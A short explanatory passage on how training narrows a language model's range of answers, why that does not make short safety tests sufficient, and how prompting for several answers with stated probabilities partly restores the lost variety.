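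How much the loss of variety matters depends on the task. Varied answers are useful to a novelist looking for a plot, but not to someone asking for the correct dose of a medicine. Narrowing a model's range of answers also doesn't make it safe to approve after a short test. A model that gives nearly the same reply every time to one message may still reply differently when that message follows thirty others, so the tester has just as many histories to consider.

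Changing the prompt can also partly reverse the narrowing, without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked the trained model to write several answers and state how probable each one was, its score rose to about 30%, or two-thirds of the original. Much of the variety was still in the model, but the usual request for a single answer did not reveal it.
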